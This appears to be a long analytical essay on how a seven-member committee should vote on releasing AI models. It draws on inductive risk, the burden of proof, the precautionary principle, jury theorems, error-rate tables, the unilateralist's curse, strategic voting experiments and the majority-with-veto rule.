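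Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists choose which errors to risk well before they report a result. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting the borderline cases as cancer increases the risk of overregulation, while not counting them increases the risk of exposing people to a dangerous chemical.

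People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a pathogen, giving a complete working procedure in 6 answers and a partial one in 14. The tester could report a success rate of 6 per cent, or 20 per cent if partial answers count. A member who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the tester counted them. In *Science, Values, and Citizens*, Douglas (2017) describes science as an ongoing process of gathering and criticising evidence. The committee would need to see some of that process to judge the figure.

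Inductive risk weakens the case for deferring to a specialist. She knows better than the lawyer whether a partial procedure would help a terrorist, but she has no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. The public's representative may have a stronger claim to decide that. *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy* (Smith, 2024) considers which values scientific advisers may use. Smith draws on an account by Lori Watson and Christie Hartley, which holds that the reasons behind a policy, including its values, must support a society in which nobody dominates others and people respect one another as equals. An adviser who gave less weight to deaths in countries where the company had no customers would presumably fail that test.

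### The burden of proof

If the evidence remains inconclusive, the burden of proof determines which side loses. In the United States, a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals already on the market, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden on the regulator. In 1991, a federal court found that the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't adequately justified its asbestos ban and overturned most of it.

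The committee's default puts the burden of proof on the company, but no test can prove that a model is harmless. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts, all failing, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried. The committee can reasonably ask the company to show that the risk is below a stated level for stated kinds of attack.

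An objector should have a lighter burden of proof than the company. If she points out that testers tried to misuse the model only in English, she has found a gap in the company's case, and she shouldn't also have to prove that the model is dangerous in other languages. A committee that demanded such proof would reverse the burden, as managers did to the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. But nobody can test everything, so no model would pass if any gap were enough to block it. The objector should therefore explain how the gap could raise the risk above the agreed level.

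Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to act is a strong form of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weaker form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists and activists went further in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

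The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both carry risks. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market, but it also keeps useful ones from patients who may die waiting. If the principle rules out every step that might cause serious harm, it rules out both approval and delay. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on dangers that are easy to picture. A committee that can easily picture an epidemic might give little thought to the patients who would go undiagnosed if it blocked approval.

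Defenders of the precautionary principle have replied by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner applies it only if nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people have little to gain beyond what the cautious option already guarantees. They should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A slightly better writing assistant that might also help someone start an epidemic could meet these conditions, but a model that might find a cure for a common fatal disease would not, because people would have too much to gain from it.

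Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) argues that a precaution must not violate the principle used to justify it. If evidence of a certain strength is enough to stop a release, equally strong evidence that the delay would cause comparable harm should count against the delay. Steel also favours the least costly precaution that meets this requirement, so a month of further tests would be better than an indefinite block if it dealt with the same danger. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider what the precautions cost.

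A strict burden of proof, like a low threshold for acceptable risk, is compatible with majority rule, because four votes can decide whether the company has met it. A single-member veto doesn't change the burden, but it lets any one member decide that the company has failed to meet it.

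## Which rule makes the less costly mistakes?

Whether one member should be able to block a release that the other six support depends on how often a lone objector is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The first is partly a question of probability, and the French mathematician Condorcet worked out a simple version of it in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. He also assumed that members make mistakes independently, so learning that the lawyer was wrong doesn't change the chance that the engineer was. Under these assumptions, the majority in a group of odd size becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia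 of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often you toss it, the more likely most tosses are to come out right.

Majority voting makes even small groups much more accurate than their individual members. If each member is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time with three members and 96.7 per cent with seven.

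The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The committee's question has one if the members have agreed how much risk is acceptable, because the model's risk is then either above or below that level. But the theorem describes each member by a single number, her chance of being right. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that this implicitly treats her as equally reliable whether the model is safe or unsafe. A member might recognise nearly every safe model but miss half of the unsafe ones, so a release committee needs two numbers for each member, her accuracy on safe models and her accuracy on unsafe ones.

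### Error rates under each quota

To begin with the simplest case, suppose both numbers are 80 per cent. Each of the seven members objects to an unsafe model 80 per cent of the time and approves a safe one 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Majority rule then approves an unsafe model if at least four members make a mistake. There are 35 ways to pick four mistaken members out of seven, 21 ways to pick five, 7 ways to pick six and one way to pick all seven, so the chance is:

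35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³ + 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 3.3 per cent

The chance that majority rule blocks a safe model is the same, because that also takes four mistakes. With a higher quota, it takes more mistakes to approve an unsafe model and fewer to block a safe one.

| Rule | Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
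| Three-member veto | 5 of 7 | 0.47% | 14.8% |
| Two-member veto | 6 of 7 | 0.037% | 42.3% |
| Single-member veto | 7 of 7 | 0.0013% | 79.0% |

The single-member veto lets through about one unsafe model in 78,000, but it blocks almost four out of five safe ones. The best row depends on how many of the models are unsafe and how bad each error is.

### When a few objections should be enough

Suppose that 10 per cent of the models that reach the committee are unsafe. Before anyone votes, the odds that a particular model is unsafe are 1 to 9. A member is four times as likely to object to an unsafe model as to a safe one (80 per cent against 20), so each objection multiplies these odds by four. Each approval divides them by four. After *k* objections and 7 − *k* approvals, the odds that the model is unsafe are:

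(1 ÷ 9) × 4^*k* ÷ 4^(7 − *k*) = 4^(2*k* − 7) ÷ 9

The committee should block the model if approving it would do more harm in expectation than blocking it. This is the case when a wrongful approval is more than 9 × 4^(7 − 2*k*) times as harmful as a wrongful block.

| Objectors out of seven | Chance that the model is unsafe | Block if a wrongful approval is more than this many times as costly |
|---|---|---|
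| 4 | 31% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 36 |
| 2 | 0.17% | 576 |
| 1 | 0.011% | 9,216 |

Counting cases gives the same thresholds. Of 10,000 models, 1,000 are unsafe and 9,000 are safe. Replacing majority rule with a three-member veto prevents about 29 wrongful approvals and adds about 1,032 wrongful blocks, or about 36 for each wrongful approval prevented.

Majority rule is therefore best at the nine-to-one ratio in the earlier examples. Under Rae's assumptions, a member with the same ratio preferred unanimity, but she only wanted her own opinion to prevail and could learn nothing from her colleagues' votes about whether it was correct. Here the votes are evidence of whether the model is safe, so if six members approve and one objects, the model is much less likely to be unsafe than before the review, when the chance was 10 per cent.

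A ratio of 9,216 or higher could be reasonable if the model might start an epidemic that kills millions and blocking it would deprive users of a month's convenience. But above 147,456, even unanimous approval by seven members of this quality wouldn't justify a release, so the company would need better tests or more reviewers.

*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a committee of a given size choosing between two options, and the thresholds above are a special case of it. The rule allows for one kind of mistake being worse than the other, for one situation being more common than the other, and for members who differ in skill. The calculation is the same as before, except that each member's vote changes the odds by a factor that depends on her skill. If the cybersecurity specialist is right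 95 per cent of the time, her objection multiplies the odds by 19 instead of 4, so it counts for slightly more than two ordinary objections.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, had already studied committees of equally skilled members. They compared the expected loss from bad projects with the expected gain from good ones if a group approved everything without review. Majority rule is best if the two are equal and members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one. With 10 per cent of models unsafe, the two are equal when the loss from approving an unsafe model is nine times the gain from approving a safe one.

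The best quota rises as the proposals get worse. If half the models were unsafe, three objectors should be able to block a release when a wrongful approval is more than 4 times as costly as a wrongful rejection. If only 1 per cent were unsafe, that threshold would be 396 times. Better reviewers lower the best quota when the cost ratio is high. If members are right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold for three objectors rises from 36 to 81, because the four approvals against them are stronger evidence. Companies that hire more skilled reviewers therefore need a veto less, as long as the reviewers remain independent.

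Sah and Stiglitz also compared committees with hierarchies, in which each level must approve a proposal before the next level reviews it. A seven-level hierarchy approves the same proposals as a seven-member committee that requires unanimity, but it can stop at the first objection. In the example, it would need about four reviews on average for a safe model and just over one for an unsafe one, while the committee always needs seven. But if each review takes a week, a model that passes every level waits seven weeks, whereas committee members can work at the same time and finish in one.

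### Members who lean towards approval

Suppose instead that the seven members want the launch to succeed and tend to approve the model when they are unsure. Each approves 95 per cent of safe models, but also 60 per cent of unsafe ones.

| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 71% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 42% | 0.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 16% | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 2.8% | 30% |

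The majority now approves more unsafe models than a single member would. If 10 per cent of models are unsafe and a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the best quota is six. Nobody is more cautious than in the first example, but two objections are stronger evidence that a model is unsafe when they come from people who rarely object.

Marshall and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this failure. A larger group will make fewer errors of both kinds only if the share of votes it requires for approval lies between the rate at which members approve bad proposals and the rate at which they approve good ones. For the lenient members, the share must be between 60 and 95 per cent, so a majority of four sevenths is too low. For the members in the first example, it must be between 20 and 80 per cent, so unanimity is too high. Under unanimity, a committee of 15 such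 members would block more than 96 per cent of safe models.

Members may also lean one way because they consider one error worse than the other. Marshall and colleagues note that Ben-Yashar and Nitzan treated members' error rates as fixed, whereas people who fear one error more will demand less evidence before acting to avoid it. Suppose a wrongful approval is 90 times as bad as a wrongful block. If members ignore this difference and report what they see, as in the first example, the company should use a three-member veto. But if each member allows for the difference in her own vote, and the evidence follows the bell curves that Marshall and colleagues use, she will object to about 99 per cent of unsafe models and 70 per cent of safe ones. Even majority rule would then block 87 per cent of safe models, and the best rule would release any model that at least two of the seven members approved.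 A company that tells its reviewers to object whenever in doubt and also gives each of them a veto is therefore allowing twice for the harm of a wrongful approval.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because voters who never influence each other still share evidence, methods and ways of thinking. If one member is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

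Suppose all seven members rely on one test report, which misleads all of them 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases each judges independently and is right 89 per cent of the time, so each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall. Majority rule now makes each kind of error in 10.4 per cent of cases. Requiring unanimity reduces wrongful approvals only to 10.0 per cent, because nobody objects when the report misleads everyone, but it raises wrongful blocks to 60.5 per cent.

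If we consider separately the cases in which the report is sound and those in which it misleads, the members' remaining mistakes may well be independent within each set. But when the report misleads, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem's competence assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem under weaker assumptions, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

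Real experts gain from pooling their judgements. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that larger groups of radiologists detected more true cases and raised fewer false alarms, and did better than the best radiologist in the group. The gains levelled off at about nine members. For the committee, a second independent test would probably help more than having several extra people read the first one.

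### Fourteen AI judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a minority veto on 14 large language models that shared a bias towards approval. Each model wrote comments to help high-school students correct their 366 faulty Python programs, and all 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent of them invalid.

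Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. Under majority rule, the group rejected 19.2 per cent of the invalid comments. When any four judges could reject a comment, the group rejected 30.9 per cent of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid ones.

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. For the six models the experts had checked, the largest error was 4.8 percentage points with the majority vote and 2.8 with the four-judge veto. But the researchers needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best number. They reduced the largest error to 1.2 points with a statistical method that used labelled comments from five models to correct for each judge's bias.

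The veto can estimate the share of valid comments accurately even if it misjudges many individual comments. At the study's average rates, about 75 of 1,000 comments would be invalid, and the veto would accept 52 of those while rejecting about 42 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimate is about right. A release committee's errors don't cancel this way, because blocking a safe model doesn't make up for approving a dangerous one.

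The judges' errors in the study were also strongly correlated. All 14 judges missed 26 per cent of the invalid comments. If each had independently caught a fifth of them, all 14 would have missed only about 4 per cent. Even if any single judge could have vetoed a comment, the panel would therefore have caught at most 74 per cent of the invalid ones. This supports a minority veto for reviewers who are known to be too lenient, but a veto can do little about errors they all make.

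Missing votes also affected the results. At first, the judges failed to give a usable verdict 9.7 per cent of the time, and the majority's worst error was 14.8 points. The veto was almost unaffected, because a missing verdict didn't count as an objection. Requiring 10 of the 14 judges to approve each comment did slightly worse than the veto, because under that rule a missing verdict counted against the comment, as an abstention does on the committee of seven.

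### A danger only one member can see

Suppose a model can help make a pathogen more infectious, and only the specialist in biological weapons can recognise this. The other six members find nothing wrong and approve. Majority rule and the two-member and three-member vetoes all miss the danger every time. A designated veto catches it whenever the specialist does, so if the specialist recognises such dangers 80 per cent of the time, it misses only 20 per cent of them.

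Under the earlier formula, one objection should block a release only if a wrongful approval is more than 9,216 times as costly as a wrongful block, but that formula assumes the six approvals are informative. Here they aren't, because the six members would have approved whether or not the danger was real. Only the specialist's objection changes the odds of danger, raising them from 1:9 to 4:9, so it should block the release if a wrongful approval is more than 2.25 times as costly as a wrongful block. The vote is six to one in both cases, so the committee can't tell from the count alone whether the approvals are informative.

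A single-member veto would also let the specialist block the release, but it would block more safe models than a designated veto. Suppose the specialist wrongly objects to 20 per cent of safe models, and each of the other six members objects to 5 per cent of models for reasons unrelated to any real danger. With a single-member veto, the committee catches 85 per cent of the dangerous models and blocks 41 per cent of the safe ones, compared with 80 per cent and 20 per cent under a designated veto.

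*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted vote, a qualified majority or the judgement of a single expert. One expert's judgement can be the best rule even when others can also see the danger. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common and the two errors are equally bad. If one member of a panel of seven is a specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time, and the other six are each right 60 per cent of the time, her vote changes the odds that a model is safe by a factor of 19. The other six votes together change them by a factor of at most 1.5⁶, or about 11, so she should decide alone.

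However, each additional designated veto increases the share of safe models that are rejected. If all four specialists on the committee hold one, and each independently objects to 20 per cent of safe models, 59 per cent of safe models will fail. The company must also know in advance which specialist can recognise each danger. A flaw that arises only when a model combines laboratory software with a cyberattack may not fit clearly into either specialist's field, and each may assume that the other is responsible for it.

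### Trying again

A company can resubmit a blocked model. Suppose it submits a model up to three times without changing it, and seven new reviewers judge it independently each time. An unsafe model has three chances to be approved, while a safe one stays blocked only if it fails all three reviews. If a rule approves unsafe models at rate *a* and blocks safe ones at rate *b* in a single review, the rates after three attempts are 1 − (1 − *a*)³ and *b*³.

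| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved, one attempt | Unsafe models approved, three attempts | Safe models blocked, one attempt | Safe models blocked, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 9.7% | 3.3% | 0.004% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.47% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 0.32% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.037% | 0.11% | 42.3% | 7.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0013% | 0.004% | 79.0% | 49.4% |

If 10 per cent of models are unsafe and the cost ratio is nine to one, allowing three attempts instead of one raises the best quota from four votes to five, ignoring the cost of delay. Requiring five votes with three attempts produces fewer errors of both kinds than majority rule with one attempt, although it can take 21 reviewers. A company that allows resubmission can therefore use a stricter rule for each attempt, and has more reason to do so.

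The figures change again if the same seven people review the model each time. If they have learned nothing new, they will probably vote as before, so resubmission achieves little. Resubmission is most useful when the company has fixed the fault that members objected to, because the committee is then judging a safer model. The worst case is a company that changes nothing and looks for more lenient reviewers.

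In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, any unit of an organisation can approve a project, and a project that one unit rejects goes to another. Competing AI companies can form something similar without intending to. If five companies have comparable models with the same hidden danger, and each company's committee decides by majority, the chance that at least one releases its model is 15.6 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for a single company. If each of the five uses a three-member veto instead, the chance that at least one releases its model is 2.3 per cent.

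### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about situations in which any one of several people can act for the whole group. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, where there were almost none. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. When anyone can act, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result, and the most optimistic person in a large group is likely to be too optimistic. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, arises even if everyone wants only the common good and nobody is biased.

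In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error that follows a bell curve, and acts if her estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the typical error is 1, a person alone would act about 16 per cent of the time. If several people can each act, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent with four people and 70 per cent with seven.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can stop something, because the most pessimistic member then decides. They illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Their modern example is the veto held by the permanent members of the UN Security Council. If releasing a model has a true value of +1 and any of the committee's seven members can block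 it, at least one does so 70 per cent of the time, whereas a majority would block it only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

They suggest a majority vote as one remedy because it follows the middle estimate instead of the most extreme one. A single-member veto prevents reckless releases, but it replaces a bias towards action with a bias towards inaction. The veto can still be the better rule if a wrongful release would do enough harm, as the cost thresholds showed.

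Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge a difficulty for their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, cites the historical record as evidence against their principle. But the record of people who acted alone is a poor guide to how a veto would perform, since many of them had to defy someone who wanted to stop them.

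Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse doesn't affect every group of this kind. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people can avoid it without talking to each other. A member who holds a veto should suppose that the other six have approved, since only then does her veto make a difference. If they are as skilled as she is and judged independently, their approvals are strong evidence that she is wrong, and she should block the release only if she still thinks it too risky after taking them into account. If she has seen something that they couldn't, she has much less reason to give way. Members who reason like this won't vote as the error tables assume, because each will choose her vote with the committee's rule in mind.

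## How does the rule change what members say and how they vote?

The error rates calculated so far assume that each member votes according to what she found. But suppose the engineer on the committee of seven runs her own checks on a model and gets a worrying result. Whether she should vote against the release depends partly on the quota, because the quota determines when her vote changes the outcome.

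### When one vote decides

In the earlier example, each member reads the evidence correctly 80 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of models are unsafe, and a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful block. Based only on her own result, the engineer should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 31 per cent. That is above the 10 per cent cut-off, so she would refuse if she were deciding alone.

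Under unanimity, though, her vote matters only if the other six approve, so she, like any veto holder, should take their approvals into account. If none of the six found anything wrong, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.01 per cent, and she should approve it despite her own result. Economists call a vote that changes the outcome pivotal, and they call this way of thinking pivotal reasoning.

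The reasoning fails if everyone follows it. If members approve whether or not they have found a problem, the engineer learns nothing from six approvals, and a model could pass without an objection even if it worried all seven members. She would then be right to object. Neither always approving nor always objecting is stable for a member with a worrying result, so in theory she does each some of the time.

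In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) analysed how jurors vote when conviction must be unanimous. The committee needs unanimity to release a model, so a conviction corresponds to a release and an acquittal to holding the model back. Convicting an innocent person therefore corresponds to approving an unsafe model. Lawyers had generally assumed that requiring unanimity makes wrongful convictions rarer but leads to more acquittals of guilty people. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that it can make both errors likely when jurors reason about when their votes matter.

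In their model applied to the committee, a member who finds no problem always approves, and one who finds a problem still approves 68 per cent of the time. At that rate, each colleague's approval multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.26. Six approvals multiply the odds by four, which cancels the engineer's worrying result and leaves her at the 10 per cent cut-off, with no reason to prefer either vote. The table compares members who vote on their own findings with members who reason this way.

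| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved, plain voting | Unsafe models approved, pivotal reasoning | Safe models blocked, plain voting | Safe models blocked, pivotal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.47% | 2.5% | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.037% | 6.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0013% | 12.5% | 79.0% | 37.2% |

Majority rule gives the same results whether members vote only on their own evidence or also consider when their vote would change the outcome. A member's vote changes the outcome under majority rule when the other six split three to three. Those six votes cancel out, so she still votes on her own evidence. Unanimity, which lets any one member veto a model, looked almost perfectly safe when members voted only on their own evidence. When they vote strategically, it approves one unsafe model in eight, nearly four times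 as many as majority rule, and still blocks more than a third of the safe ones.

With these figures, a committee that required unanimity would approve about 8 per cent of unsafe models if it had three members and about 14 per cent if it had fifteen. The more colleagues a doubter has, the more reason there is to think that somebody else would have noticed a problem.

The result depends on how bad the errors are. Above the earlier threshold of 9,216, the engineer should object even if the other six approve, and unanimity would perform as shown in the plain voting columns.

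The model also treats what each member knows as fixed, though the voting rule may affect how hard members look for information. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014), an earlier version of the veto paper, cites work on this by the economist Nicola Persico. Persico found that unanimity gives people the best incentive to gather information only when the information each can get is precise enough.

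### A test with coloured balls

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people actually vote this way, using groups of three and six. Each group had to decide which of two jars it had been given, one with seven red balls and three blue or one with seven blue and three red. Each person privately saw one ball drawn from the jar, so her evidence was right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone earned more if the group chose correctly. In some sessions a majority decided, while in others the group could choose the jar that stood for conviction only if everyone voted for it.

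Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that under unanimity, people whose ball points to the other jar will vote to "convict" anyway 31 per cent of the time in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six. The participants did so about 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and about 48 per cent in groups of six. Under majority rule, most people voted as their ball suggested. So people hold back objections when a single objection would be decisive, and do so more often in larger groups, although the increase was smaller than predicted.

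Contrary to the theory, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The gap between the predicted 65 per cent and the observed 48 per cent explains much of this. If six members each vote to convict 65 per cent of the time when their ball favours acquittal, unanimity convicts about 19 per cent of innocent defendants. At 48 per cent, it convicts under 7 per cent, slightly below what a four-vote majority would produce. Some participants also voted against conviction when their ball favoured it, and under unanimity one such vote is enough to block a conviction.

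The table's third-to-last column is therefore probably too pessimistic about unanimity, and the plain-voting column is probably too optimistic about it. A real committee falls somewhere between the two, depending on how many doubters persuade themselves to approve.

### Talking before the vote

The engineer can ask her colleagues what they found instead of guessing. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) adds a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one. If the members have nearly the same tolerance for risk, each does best to report honestly, because they would all draw the same conclusion from the pooled evidence. Once three of the seven members have reported a problem, for example, everyone knows the count and votes the same way, so the quota doesn't affect the outcome.

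Coughlan also points out that when a real jury can't agree, the judge declares a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and the prosecution may try again. A juror's vote against conviction can then be pivotal in two situations, when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit. The first suggests guilt and the second innocence, so she has less reason to vote against her own evidence. A committee could copy this by requiring seven votes to approve a model and seven to reject it, with a fresh review after any other result. But as Bouton and colleagues note, the members might have to vote repeatedly on the same proposal.

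Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved a more general result in *Deliberative Voting* (2007). If members can talk before voting, every quota from two votes to six allows the committee of seven the same set of outcomes. This is because all seven can vote for whatever the discussion favoured, and no one member can then change the result by switching. Under unanimity one member can, so some of those outcomes are no longer stable, and no new ones become possible. The theorem covers only which outcomes are possible, and a committee that can reach a good outcome may still settle into a bad one.

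All of this assumes that members tell the truth. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found that unanimity supports completely honest discussion only if everyone knows that all the members want the same thing in every case. Majority rule can sometimes support it even when members are unsure of one another's aims.

Suppose the engineer tolerates more risk than her colleagues and has seen one mild warning sign. Under unanimity, she risks little by keeping it to herself. Her silence matters only if the warning would have led a stricter colleague to block a model she wants released, and she can still veto the release if the discussion brings out several more warnings and she changes her mind. Under majority rule, her silence is riskier because it might help persuade four colleagues to approve the release, and they could outvote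 her if she changed her mind.

A veto has the opposite effect on a member who opposes every release. She can block the model without convincing anybody, so she has no need to invent warnings. Under majority rule she needs three allies, which gives her a motive to exaggerate. The 2014 version of Bouton and colleagues' paper makes this point and concludes that in their setting full honesty is possible under unanimity but not under majority rule. The two results are consistent because they concern members with opposite biases. Giving everyone a veto removes an opponent's reason to exaggerate but makes it safe for a supporter to conceal information. At a company that earns money from releases, concealment by supporters is probably the greater danger.

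Calhoun expected vetoes to make people listen to one another. Feddersen, describing his research to a university magazine, was more sceptical, saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (Chen, 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

His result with Austen-Smith concerns claims that nobody can check. When people can back their claims with verifiable evidence, the ranking can reverse, and unanimity can become the only rule that always leads to full disclosure. If a supporter shows no test results, her colleagues may suspect that they are bad, and under unanimity one suspicious colleague can stop the release. How honestly members of a safety committee speak may therefore depend less on its quota than on whether they bring test logs or only their impressions.

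Experiments suggest that people are more candid than the theory predicts. In Guarnaschelli and colleagues' straw polls, participants mostly revealed the ball they had seen. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let groups of nine exchange messages freely before voting by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. They also varied how far members' interests conflicted by paying some people more for one outcome than for the other.

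In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, nine people who share an interest and each have a 70 per cent chance of being right choose correctly about 90 per cent of the time under majority rule and about 66 per cent under unanimity. When participants could not exchange messages, the rules produced clearly different results, in the direction the theory predicts. When they could, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. Participants wrote to the whole group, usually told the truth about what they had seen, and then decided as the messages suggested, even in groups whose members had conflicting interests.

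This is the strongest evidence that the choice of quota matters less than the error tables imply, but it depends on talk being easy. When experimenters charge people to send messages, the differences between the rules return. Speaking up on a committee has other burdens, such as spending an evening writing up an odd result or irritating a manager who wants to launch on Monday.

Important information can also fail to reach a committee. Bouton and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council in March 1994, shortly before the genocide in Rwanda. Several key actors knew that militias were training in large numbers, that weapons were being stockpiled, and that officials were registering Tutsis in the capital. They had not shared this intelligence with the Council when it took its main decisions.

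### Objecting without blocking

Under unanimity, a member with a moderate doubt must either hide it or stop the release. Under the *k*-veto rule, a release needs *k* votes and no vetoes, so she can also vote against the release without vetoing it. In the simplest version, *k* is a majority.

The rule works because it changes when the engineer's vote is pivotal. Her choice between "for" and "against" matters only if nobody has vetoed the release and exactly three of the other six have voted for it. In that case, three colleagues have found a problem and three haven't, so their findings cancel out and her own result should decide. She and everyone else can therefore vote according to what they found. If all seven want the same thing, they make each kind of error 3.3 per cent of the time, just as under majority rule, but any one of them can still veto the release.

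A member who shares the group's aims should use her veto only when her evidence is strong enough to outweigh everything the others might know. Bouton and colleagues give an exact condition. If a clean result is four times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one, a member should always veto after a bad result only if that result is at least 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely to come from an unsafe model as from a safe one. A test would meet that standard if it caught three quarters of unsafe models and raised a false alarm on only one safe model in about 5,500. A recording of the model explaining a working attack to a tester step by step might meet it, while an ambiguous score on a questionnaire would not. If the evidence is somewhat below the threshold, members should veto some of the time.

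Majority rule with a veto never does worse than unanimity in the basic model, and it usually does better. Bouton and colleagues prove this for groups of any size whose members weigh the two errors alike. For groups of three in which some members are more cautious than others, they compared the rules numerically, varying the members' caution, the share of cautious members and the quality of the evidence in steps of 0.001. Majority rule with a veto did better at every point. In some of these cases, a cautious member votes "against" when her evidence is good and vetoes when it is bad, so someone reading the record would be wrong to take "against" as a sign that she had found a problem.

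Even so, no single value of *k* is best for every question. The ideal number of approvals changes if bad news is much more informative than good news, or the reverse. A committee that reviews many kinds of model would have to choose one number and accept that that number will sometimes be wrong.

The assumptions about what members want are more of a problem for a release committee. In the model, each member either shares the common aim or prefers the status quo whatever the evidence, and members of the second type always veto. This suits an international organisation, where a country may have a vital interest that it is entitled to protect. On a safety committee, a member who would oppose any release might have a stake in a rival company. If each of the seven had a 5 per cent chance of being such a person, there would be a 30 per cent chance that at least one was, and the committee would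 then approve nothing. Unanimity has the same weakness, so this is a reason to prefer majority rule to both unanimity and the *k*-veto rule.

The voting model leaves out members who favour every release. The 2014 version says including them would have added little, because the paper deals with groups that want to change the status quo only if the change makes nobody worse off. At an AI company, members who favour every release may be the more common type. Suppose three of the seven members always vote for release and the other four vote according to what they see. An unsafe AI model then needs only one mistaken vote from the four to pass, which happens 59 per cent of the time unless somebody vetoes. To compensate, the four would have to use their vetoes much more readily than they should in the basic model, or the company would have to raise *k*.

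Under the rule, a committee can also act as it would under plain unanimity. If each member expects the others to ignore the "against" option and either approve or veto, she has no reason to use it herself. Bouton and colleagues consider this less likely. They compared the rule with unanimity in laboratory experiments (*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, 2017) and found strong support on the whole for the claim that majority rule with a veto works better.

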